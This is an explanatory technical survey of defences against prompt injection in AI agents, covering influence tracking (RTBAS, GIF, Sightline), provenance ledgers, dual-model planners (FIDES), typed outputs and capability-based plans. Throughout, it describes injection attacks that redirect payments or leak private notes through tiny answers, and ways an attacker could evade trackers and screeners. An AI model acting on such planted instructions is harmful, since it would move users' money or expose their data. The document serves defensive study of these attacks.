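When ordinary software adds two numbers, a tracker can follow the instruction and give the sum the labels of those two numbers and no others. Where it can't read the code, it relies on a data-flow summary, which lists the inputs that reach the output. Security researchers have written such summaries for the Android system, for example. A summary works because a function treats its inputs the same way each time, and a language model doesn't. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* that the same text may come back translated, reduced to a score from 1 to 5 or turned into program code, depending on the prompt around it. They distinguish five levels at which an input can survive:

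| What the model did with the input | Example |
|---|---|
| Copied it | "GDP of France" appears unchanged in the answer |
| Reworded it | "fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| Compressed it | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| Reduced it to a signal | A product review becomes the rating "4" |
| Left no trace of it | "You are a helpful assistant" has no visible effect |

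The reviewer's text determined the rating "4", but a search for copied strings would miss the connection. More generally, *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) states that any input token (a word or part of a word) may influence any output token. The safe rule is therefore to join every label in the context and put the result on the output.

A second model can instead read each call afterwards and judge which inputs reached the output. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 expert-annotated pairs of inputs and outputs and got an F1 score of 0.923, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But checking every input at every step is slow, and the labels then depend on the second model's judgement.

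### How one web page blocks later work

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, pay the rent and move a dentist's appointment. The agent has a single label for its whole context, and it can take consequential actions only when that label is "trusted".

| Step | Context before the call | Check | Did the recipe page affect the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the landlord's account | Trusted | Allowed | No, not opened yet |
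| 2. Open a recipe page | Trusted | Allowed | No, not opened yet |
| 3. Order coconut and cocoa powder | Untrusted | Stopped | Yes |
| 4. Pay the rent | Untrusted | Stopped | No |
| 5. Move the appointment | Untrusted | Stopped | No |

Step 3 is a sensible place to ask the user, because the page's author wrote the shopping list. Steps 4 and 5 show label creep, so the user has to answer three prompts when one would have been enough. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a similar recipe example and warns that people who see constant prompts start approving them mindlessly or give up on the system.

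The last two answers in the table are "No" only if the recipe page had no hidden instructions. If it had an instruction to pay the rent into a different account, and the model followed it, step 4 would need the untrusted label. The request and the tools are the same in both cases, so nobody can exempt the rent payment in advance. A selective tracker has to work out what influenced each call in each run, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

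### Leaving out what the model doesn't need

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) presents an early selective method, which keeps only the labels of the inputs that influenced an output. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the method searches for the smallest set of inputs from which the model still produces a similar output. Siddiqui and colleagues tried one version that supplies retrieved documents in the prompt and another built on a nearest-neighbour language model, which predicts text partly by looking up similar passages. In more than 85% of cases in an agent setting, their method did better than asking the model to predict its own output's label. That is a rather weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't measure how often the method drops a label it should have kept.

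The search also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of input sets to try. A faster version searches over security levels instead, but Zhong and colleagues calculate that it still needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six levels.

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, replaces this search with a single guess and then makes the model work within it:

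1. The software divides the agent's history into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener picks the regions that matter for the next step.
3. The software joins the labels of those regions.
4. It redacts every region whose label is not at or below the result.
5. The model proposes its next call from what remains. The software checks the joined label against the rule for that tool and asks the user if the call would break it.

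When the agent in the example goes to pay the rent, the screener should select the user's request and the landlord's account details. Both are trusted, so the software redacts the recipe page and the payment doesn't need the user's confirmation.

Redaction protects the user against many of the screener's mistakes. If the screener overlooks the recipe page, the page is hidden from the model. The task may then fail, but an instruction on the page can't influence the payment without its label. Zhong and colleagues conclude that wrong decisions by the screener cannot compromise security. This is a little overstated, because the screener reads the whole history before choosing what the model sees. A web page might cause the screener to hide a confidential note that warns against a payment. The model would then pay without having seen the note, and the payment would count as trusted.

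Two screeners were tested. One is a language model that receives the history with numbered regions and names the relevant ones. The other uses attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A small open model computes these weights, and a network trained on 40 AgentDojo cases uses them to decide whether each region is relevant. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

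With GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke its rules. In one office task it failed to track a possible injection because the text was labelled as the user's own. In runs without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. On the Slack tasks it fell further, to 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on a web page's contents. Selective tracking can't help there, since the page does influence the action. Every call that broke a rule was refused in the test, so task completion would fall less if a user could approve some of them.

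A separate test measured accidental leaks in 37 hand-written tasks about shopping, payments and flights. An ideal system would ask for approval only when a call used private data.

| Approach | Tasks with a needless request | Tasks with a missing request |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 | 4 |

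A missing request usually only caused the task to fail, because the agent went ahead with the private data hidden, for example by trying to book a flight without the card number. With 37 tasks, the difference between the two screeners could easily be due to chance. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 and 9.7.

### Measuring influence with small changes

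GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, estimates how strongly each passage influenced the output. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF models a small random change *U* to the embeddings of one passage and estimates how much someone could learn about *U* from the next token *Y*. This quantity is the mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*), which is zero if the passage's embeddings have no effect on the next token.

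An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues derived an upper bound:

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> log(1 + τλ<sub>i</sub>) + *o*(τ)

Here τ is the variance of the random change, and each λ<sub>i</sub> measures how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to a change in one direction. The last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ approaches zero.

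The bound has a machine-checked proof, but it only limits how far the output would move under tiny changes to the passage. It does not cover replacing the passage with a different one. Computing every λ<sub>i</sub> is too slow, so the software estimates their sum from random probes, and the resulting bound holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend hiring at $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected text, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else. In another, an agent rewrites private notes as a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the address. GIF gives the address zero influence, so a system could drop the address's label. A measure based on attention still gives the address 9%.

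Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on AgentDojo, MSB (a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents) and AgentDAM (a benchmark of privacy leaks in the browser). They ranked the tokens behind each tool call by influence and counted how many of the top 50 belonged to a known injection or private passage. The count should be higher in runs where something went wrong. Given one such run and one good run, GIF ranks them correctly about 91% of the time on AgentDojo, 92% on MSB and 75% on AgentDAM, averaged over six models. The attention screener from RTBAS scored 84%, 76% and 57%, and guessing would score 50%.

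These figures overstate how well both methods perform, because the test software knew which tokens were injected or private. In practice, GIF shows the most influential passages to a language model, which decides whether to allow the call. With this help, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than one eightieth of the cost. This is useful for monitoring, but the final decision again depends on a model's judgement, which the proof doesn't cover.

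### A tracker with a chosen miss rate

GIF underestimates a document's influence when the model is confident in its answer. Suppose a document settles a yes-or-no question and the model answers "yes" with near certainty. A tiny change to the document barely moves that probability, so GIF reports almost no influence, even though a different document would have produced "no". *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) proves that GIF's signal shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence approaches 100%. Such confidence was common in the real programs the paper studied, where one in five outputs from Qwen3-8B left less than 1% probability for any other token.

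Deleting the passage and rerunning the model would catch the yes-or-no case, but deletion fails when the same content appears twice, because the second copy still produces the answer. Attention isn't conclusive either, because a model can attend heavily to text it doesn't use. In principle, it can also give almost no attention to a passage even though changing the passage's wording would have reversed the output. So a weak signal from any of these methods doesn't prove that a label is safe to drop.

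Sightline allows some errors and aims to control how often they occur. It runs a recorded call through the model once and measures how much attention each part of the model gave to each input while producing the output. A simple statistical classifier, trained on calls with known answers, turns these measurements into a score for each input. Inputs that score below a threshold lose their labels.

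The threshold comes from a set of calibration calls. The researchers take *n* groups of programs, pick one input that really did reach the output from each group, and sort the *n* scores. For a target miss rate α, they set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋.

With 199 groups and a target of 1%, *k* is 2. A new input drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 2 in 200.

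Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the needless labels, depending on the model, when tested with a 1% target on programs from 2,103 families of code repositories. The version of GIF that did better in the accuracy tests removed 0.6% to 12.1% under the same calibration. The benefit for ordinary programs is smaller than these figures suggest, because only 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output.

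Label creep matters more for agents. Xu and colleagues compared methods for reducing it on 120 turns from recorded AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack, with a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep, the next best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%. Sightline's episode miss rate was 3.9%, which is the chance that it drops a label it should have kept, for one such label drawn at random from an episode. When the researchers applied a rule like the trusted-action rule, it blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

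A reduction of half is worthwhile, though a user would still see many needless prompts. The security result is less certain, because a tracker that let through 8% of attack calls would still have about a 6% chance of stopping 34 in a row. The miss rate is also per call. If a secret passes through ten calls in turn, each with an independent 3.9% chance of losing its label, the label survives all ten only about 67% of the time.

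Both GIF and Sightline need access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide. A small open model can stand in for the closed one by processing the same text. Štorek and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when a model with 0.6 billion parameters stood in for one with 120 billion. Xu and colleagues got similar accuracy with stand-ins, but the models they treated as closed were open ones of modest size.

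### Estimates against an attacker

| Method | What it still guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Join every label | Data copied from the context keeps its restrictions | The original labels are right |
| RTBAS | Redacted text can't directly enter the next call | The labels are right, and nobody has manipulated what the screener hides |
| GIF | A bound on influence, with a chosen probability | The changes are very small |
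| Sightline | An average miss rate below a chosen level | New calls resemble the calibration calls |

The condition on Sightline is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that copies a customer's details into the wrong report today will probably do it in much the same way next month. It is a poor assumption about attackers, who can deliberately look for unusual text that the tracker handles badly. The proof is still valid in that case, but it doesn't apply to the calls those attackers influence.

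An attacker might look for weaknesses in the most confident outputs. In a separate analysis with a 5% target for missed influences, Sightline missed 10.1% of the real influences on the most confident fifth of outputs, and GIF missed 27.4%. An attacker who only needs the agent to answer "approve", or to choose one account from a list, is aiming at this kind of output. Xu and colleagues show that calibrating each fifth separately keeps all of them within the target, though it removes slightly fewer labels. An attacker could still search for other weaknesses.

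The training data may also miss disguised influence, because three language models decided which inputs had reached each output by looking for visible signs of them. If an attacker hides an input's influence from all three models, the training data records no influence, and the classifier may learn to drop the labels of such inputs. The agent test would not expose this, because it replayed recorded attacks that could not adapt to Sightline.

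So an estimate seems good enough to reduce confirmation prompts for actions that are easy to undo, such as moving the dentist's appointment. For payments and the release of secrets, the full join or RTBAS's redaction is safer, since a lost label could do far more harm than an extra prompt.

### Records that the agent cannot edit

A label can also get lost between tools and agents, before anyone has to estimate influence. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. Text scanners miss the instruction because it is part of an image. A tool later extracts the hidden text, one agent passes it to another, and the second agent treats it as the first agent's own work.

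Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, adds a label when a tool turns concealed content into text, for example by reading words in an image. The MCP layer, the software that handles all tool calls, marks the text as untrusted and signs the label with a key that no agent has. It also records which results depend on which others, and which untrusted texts have entered each agent's context. The layer keeps these records itself and gives the agents only reference numbers. Before a consequential action, it looks up the call's full history in both records and blocks the call if it finds untrusted text in either.

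The signature and the ledger guard against different kinds of cheating. A dishonest agent can't change "untrusted" to "trusted", because the signature would no longer match. If it instead attached a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file and didn't mention the hidden text, the signature would be valid, but the ledger would still show that the hidden text had entered the context.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 hidden instructions, combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of disguising the wording. All 24 worked without a defence, 15 got past a keyword scanner and none got past the ledger. The ledger's check doesn't depend on the wording, so this result mainly confirms that the software follows its design. The design depends on a complete list of decoding tools. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded.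 Ordinary web and mail tools would have to be on the list too, or plain-text injections would count as trusted.

The ledger doesn't estimate influence, so one untrusted text blocks every consequential action in that context until someone authorized clears it. Label creep therefore fully returns. In the test of legitimate work, the system blocked a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. Clearing that number raised completion from 67% to 100%, but the test had only three tasks.

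The stated gap is that an agent can read a hidden instruction, restate it in its own words and pass it to another agent by a route that the MCP layer doesn't handle. The ledger then has no record of the second agent receiving it, and a signature can't verify an unrecorded connection. Yocam and colleagues suggest treating everything an agent writes as untrusted once its context is untrusted. This is the full join again, and it helps only if the label reaches the second agent along with the text.

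## Hiding untrusted data behind variables and a second model

If a web page never enters the context of the model that chooses tool calls, nobody has to estimate how much the page influenced the next call. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models to keep untrusted text out of that context. The planner decides what to do next and has access to the tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison wanted an alternative to having users approve every action.

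### Two models and a controller

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes messages between the two models and keeps untrusted text in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the agent works as follows.

1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the planner only the name.
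3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into that prompt.
4. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
5. The planner writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

If the email also contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may obey, but it can only write text, and the planner never reads the instruction. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, explains that an injection can't add a tool call but can still make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong.

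The planner must also never read the quarantined model's free text, because a summary can repeat an injected instruction. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems of several agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence that breaks this rule by having the planner read the quarantined model's summary of every tool result. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out anything that looks like a directive, but an attacker's text may override them. This filter may stop many attacks, but the planner has no protection when it fails.

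Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

### How FIDES decides what to hide

In Willison's example, the planner receives none of the email. FIDES, the Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, hides only data that would raise the label of the planner's context.

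1. A tool returns a result in labelled parts, such as a list of emails with a date, a subject and a body for each.
2. The software compares each part's label with the context's label. If ℓ<sub>part</sub> ⊑ ℓ<sub>context</sub>, the part enters the context as ordinary text.
3. Otherwise, the software stores the part and its label under a new name, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. Only the name enters the context, so the context's label stays the same.
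4. The planner can then do one of three things with the variable:
   - It can pass the name to a tool. The software swaps in the contents just before the call, and the argument keeps its own label.
   - It can ask the quarantined model about the contents. The answer goes into another variable, labelled with the join of the context's label and those of all the variables in the question.
   - It can open the variable. The contents enter the context, and the context's label rises.
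5. Before each tool call, the policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments.

The simple agent loop gives every tool-call argument the label of the whole context. FIDES can label arguments separately, so a message can have a trusted recipient and an untrusted body. An agent can then send a colleague the results of a web search without the contents of the web pages determining who receives them.

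This would also reduce the label creep in the earlier example, where opening a recipe page stopped a rent payment. FIDES would store the page in a variable, so the context would still be trusted when the agent paid the rent. The grocery order would combine a trusted decision to order with an untrusted shopping list. The user would have to approve the order only if the rule covered the list.

The planner can sometimes work from the structure of a result alone. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants Alice added to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. Costa and colleagues gave this task to a simpler planner that could pass variables but not open them. It counted the messages in each channel and added Alice to `#get_channels-result-0-3#` without reading any channel names. But structure isn't entirely safe either, because anyone who can post in a channel can change the count.

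Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework. By default, the framework hides every untrusted result from the planner, so processing the text requires a second model call, which can use a cheaper model. Developers can turn hiding off and rely on the policy checks alone, but the planner then reads any injected instructions.

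According to the announcement, results from a tool that a developer forgot to label would count as trusted, so an injection in them would enter the planner's context. Microsoft's documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public. This default hides the text from the planner but doesn't stop the agent from publishing it, so developers still have to label private data.

### Three requests about the same inbox

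How much an agent can do without reading untrusted text depends on the task. Costa and colleagues compare three requests.

To send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack, the planner makes one call to fetch the emails and another to send `#read_emails_0` to the colleague. It doesn't need access to the emails' contents.

**Summarise the three emails and send the summary.** The planner calls the quarantined model to summarise the emails, then sends `#query_llm_0`, the variable that holds the summary. Again, no untrusted text reaches the planner.

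**Create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting.** Here the planner can't choose its next step without learning something from the emails. It could open them, but then it would read any injected instructions. FIDES's solution has five steps:

1. The planner fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
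3. It opens that answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable, unopened, to the calendar tool.

The first two tasks are data-independent, because one sequence of actions works whatever the emails say. The calendar task is data-dependent. More precisely, let *D* be the set of possible states of the user's data, and let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

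⋂<sub>*d*∈*D*</sub> *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅.

Questions to a model don't count as actions here, and a call that passes a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable contains. The calendar task fails the test because it requires creating an event only if the inbox contains a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks in this way:

| Environment | Data-independent, variables are enough | Data-independent, needs the quarantined model | Data-dependent |
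|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

About a fifth of all the tasks are data-dependent, but the share is more than two fifths in banking and Slack. The benchmark's mix of tasks therefore strongly affects how useful a dual-model agent appears.

Some data-dependent tasks don't reduce to a yes-or-no question. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the pattern has no solution when the untrusted data specifies which actions to take. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says. The planner has to open the file, and the policy then blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended result, since the policy can't distinguish a landlord's real instructions from an attacker's.

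### Answers too small to hold an instruction

Willison's proposal allowed one exception to the rule against passing the quarantined model's answers back to the planner. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and then show it to the planner. FIDES extends this with constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model produce only output of a chosen type. Even if an injection controls the quarantined model, the answer to a yes-or-no question can only be "true" or "false".

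FIDES adds the type to the data's label. Types have an order, like the other parts of a label:

yes-or-no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email carries at most about 1.6. Free text has no such limit and can contain a complete instruction.

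A policy can therefore let an agent create a calendar event after opening an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not after opening untrusted free text. Allowing the first case is endorsement, the deliberate treatment of untrusted data as trusted. The call still breaks the strict trusted-action rule, because a stranger's email influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues accept this because a yes-or-no answer is unlikely to contain an injection.

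But they left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with three agents. The quarantined model could return numbers, yes-or-no answers, choices from a list the developer had checked, and short lists of these. It could also store free text in variables that the planner couldn't read.

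The shopping agent had to judge products partly by their reviews, which anyone could write. The quarantined model gave each review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product, and another for relevance. The planner saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent received a list of possible meeting times instead of the other person's emails.

The bug-fixing agent was harder to design because a bug report contains a lot of useful detail. The quarantined model reduced each report to a bug category, an estimate of difficulty, and a list of file and line numbers for suspicious places in the code. Another model, which had not seen the report, used this to write three repair plans. A judge that had seen the report then chose the best plan, but could return only its number. The agent that made the repair could therefore follow a detailed plan without reading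 anything the attacker had written.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without the defence | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected, since the injected text never reached the planner. The completion rates are more informative. Ratings and meeting times fit into small types with no measurable loss, but the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to losing the written context in bug reports, which a list of line numbers can't replace. They also needed considerable testing to find a format that worked for bugs, so developers can't expect to get this protection by turning on a setting.

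A form with one free-text field is as dangerous as free text if the planner opens it. A whole number can't express an instruction directly, but it can encode any text, including a stolen password, unless its range is small, such as a score from 0 to 10. If the output type is too narrow, the model may have to guess, for example when it can answer only "yes" or "no" about an unclear email. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep working across several requests, instructs its quarantined model to report failure explicitly if the output format allows it.

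### What a hostile email can still do

A hostile email can make the quarantined model summarise it falsely. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. If the model summarises three emails together, the hostile email could also change what the summary says about the other two. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant recommend a place as "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". FIDES doesn't try to prevent this, because the attack neither changes the agent's actions nor reveals a secret. But the recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an application can mark it as untrusted on the user's screen or refuse to show it.

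False content can do more harm as an argument to a tool. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the planner has the quarantined model extract the account number. An attacker who can alter the invoice can supply a different number, and the planner will still make the planned call. The trusted-action rule stops this payment if it covers the account number. But in their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues checked only the label on the decision to pay, not the labels on the arguments, so a company that copied this policy would be open to the attack.

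The quarantined model can also leak a secret if it sees the secret together with hostile text. In one of Dongol's examples, the planner gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks for a reply, and sends that reply to the outsider. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes. Labels prevent the leak, but they also block harmless replies, as they did with Alex's reply to Marco. If the reply doesn't need the notes, the planner can avoid the problem by giving the quarantined model only the email.

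Private data can also leak through text shown to the user. Willison describes an injection that makes the quarantined model encode private text and output instructions for the user to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. The agent makes no forbidden call because the user sends the data. The controller also has to block images and links to unapproved sites.

If the planner opens *k* yes-or-no answers that an attacker controls, the attacker can choose among as many as 2<sup>*k*</sup> paths through the task, or 1,024 after ten answers. Every path consists of calls the planner already allowed, which limits the damage, but the attacker may be able to combine those calls in a way the user would not want. The type labels don't show this accumulation because the join of two yes-or-no types is also yes-or-no, so the context has the same type after ten answers as after one. A policy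 would need a separate count to limit the total.

Secrets can leak in the same way, as with the "rich!" email. In Dongol's example, a planner sends an outsider "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, and an injection can make that answer depend on the user's notes. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a single run can't tell whether a small value that FIDES let through was a harmless release or a real leak.

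Having a separate model read each document can limit an attacker's influence. Willison describes an agent that looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. For each file, a separate model tells the agent only whether the file is relevant. With 100 files, the agent receives 100 yes-or-no answers, and an attacker who controls one file can change only the answer for that file, which could cause it to be sent to accounting.

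### Clumsy use of variables

Some tasks that the rules allow still fail because the planner uses variables badly. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, confused variable names when it served as the planner. In one Slack task, it looked up the list of channels although the user had already named the right one, which needlessly made the context untrusted. It could write good questions for the quarantined model, but not consistently. A stronger reasoning model made fewer of these mistakes.

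The planner can make many kinds of mistakes, as its instructions show. They specify four naming formats for variables, prohibit invented names and require a separate question for each fact. Constrained decoding could restrict the planner to existing names, but the planner could still pick the wrong one.

When the planner can't see the data, it may also guess. In one banking task, the user asked for the price of a New Year's gift. The payment descriptions were hidden, so the planner reported the amount of the only payment dated 1 January. In another task, the planner had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. AgentDojo counted both as successes, and neither broke a rule. Costa and colleagues would prefer the planner to stop and ask for more information.

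The planner in these tests also had no access to the hidden data's labels. When a user wanted a password-reset link from the mailbox, the planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones and failed to return the right link. Microsoft suggests showing planners the labels and the policies so they can choose steps the policy engine will allow.

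## Fixing the plan in advance and limiting authority by capability

A planner that works with variables still chooses each step after the previous one finishes, and it may read a variable's contents when it can't continue otherwise. An agent can instead write its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything else, so a stranger's text can't change which tools run. But even a sensible plan can do damage if a malicious value reaches a powerful tool. Operating system designers addressed a similar problem decades ago with capabilities.

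### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a shared compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

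Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and no way to keep them apart. Having the compiler check file names would not have fixed this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and programmers would have had to update the check whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

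A capability is an unforgeable permission to do a specific thing with a specific object. *Early Capability Architectures* credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the term in 1966. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the output file. Each capability identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to change the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and the file's name alone does not permit writing.

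An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. In the attack through GitHub's MCP server, the agent used a developer's access to private code on behalf of a stranger who had no such access. But capabilities alone would have been only a partial remedy. The compiler's code determined which output went to which file, so each capability was always used for its intended purpose. In an ordinary agent, the model chooses where data goes, and a planted instruction can change that choice. An agent with one capability to read a private repository and another to write to a public one can still copy code between them.

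### Capabilities and labels together

A capability determines what an agent may do with an object, while a label records where data came from and who may read it. A capability to push code to a public repository permits the push whatever the code contains, so only a label can stop the agent from publishing a secret key. Labels alone would let harmless public text go to any repository, including ones the user never meant the agent to touch. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) therefore requires both checks.

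Labels can also restrict how an agent fills in the details of a capability. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one GitHub issue in a named repository. If the extraction tool returns all the PDF text as a single string, the planner may use a table heading as the repository name and create the issue in the wrong place, even though no attacker is involved. Requiring the repository name to come only from the user's request would prevent this error and still let the PDFs supply the text of the issue.

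The terminology is confusing because CaMeL uses "capabilities" for information attached to each value. According to *SPA*, this information records where a value came from and who may receive it, so it is closer to a label than to Hardy's grants. CaMeL's planner translates the user's request into code, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted text but cannot change that code. Each tool has its own policy, which can express finer distinctions than a simple ordering of labels, but someone has to write every policy correctly.

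### A planner that sees only trusted results

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an early agent that separates planning from execution. The planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format that names a tool or model and its inputs. It can refer to an earlier result by number without seeing the contents. A security monitor, which is ordinary software, shows the planner only results from trusted sources.

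In the main example, the user wants to notify a manager if any budget mentioned in recent emails exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and an attacker's email containing instructions to send the budgets elsewhere. The user's settings count colleagues as trusted, so the planner receives the two figures but not the attacker's email, and decides to notify the manager.

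The agent's next step can depend on what it reads, as long as the source is trusted. If the only budget over $1,000 had been in an email from a supplier who was not on the trusted list, the planner would not have seen the figure. The agent might then have notified nobody, and the user would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Wu and colleagues prove a property that they call execution trace non-compromise. Let *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the information available to the agent that agree on everything trusted. For any request *q* and any sequence of steps π,

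Pr[π | *q*, *Q*<sub>1</sub>] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*<sub>2</sub>].

An attacker who can change only untrusted data therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. The design seems to have one gap, because the planner writes a new step when a step fails, and hostile data might be able to cause a failure. The property also covers only the steps, so a hostile invoice can still supply the account number for a payment the user requested. *SPA* notes that the system doesn't check the trust level of every argument.

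The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on a benchmark of injections, treating every tool result as untrusted. In ordinary agents, plain injections succeeded in 17.4% to 51.6% of cases, depending on the model. Their system reduced this to zero for all four models, as expected, because the planner saw none of the injected text. They measured usefulness on three other benchmarks. With GPT-4 Turbo, their system got 95% to 100% of final results right, compared with 90% to 100% for an ordinary agent. The security and usefulness tests used different tasks, so they don't measure how much work the system can finish when the data it needs is untrusted.

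### Checking a whole plan before it runs

Denning's method of checking flows in advance needs a program, which an ordinary agent doesn't have. *SPA* has the planner write one for each request.

1. The planner receives the request, a list of tools, and descriptions of any results stored from earlier requests. It writes a complete plan.
2. The software checks that the plan is well formed.
3. It follows the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if any tool call would break that tool's policy. No tool has run yet.
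4. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it without adding, removing or reordering steps.

A failure at any stage ends the request. The planner receives no error details and can't try again, since feedback could let tool results influence the next plan. This avoids the possible gap in the design by Wu and colleagues and the leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's retries. But a single badly written plan makes the task fail.

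The planning language has only six kinds of step. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question the quarantined model, display something, choose between two branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. It can't do arithmetic or build text from templates. These limits let the checker determine, without running the plan, where every value could go.

### The program-counter label

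A fixed plan can still contain a choice that depends on untrusted data. For example, the plan might tell the agent to create a calendar event only if the quarantined model finds a meeting request in an email. Even if the user supplied all the event's details, a stranger's email would determine whether the agent created it.

SPA handles such choices with a program-counter label, which combines the labels of everything that determined whether the current step would run. The name comes from the part of a processor that keeps track of the next instruction. At the start of a plan, this label, *pc*, is the label of the user's request. Inside a branch whose condition has the label ℓ<sub>cond</sub>, it becomes

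*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ ℓ<sub>cond</sub>.

In a loop, the label of the list takes the place of ℓ<sub>cond</sub>. A step that uses values with labels ℓ<sub>1</sub>, …, ℓ<sub>n</sub> then has the label

ℓ<sub>step</sub> = *pc* ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub>.

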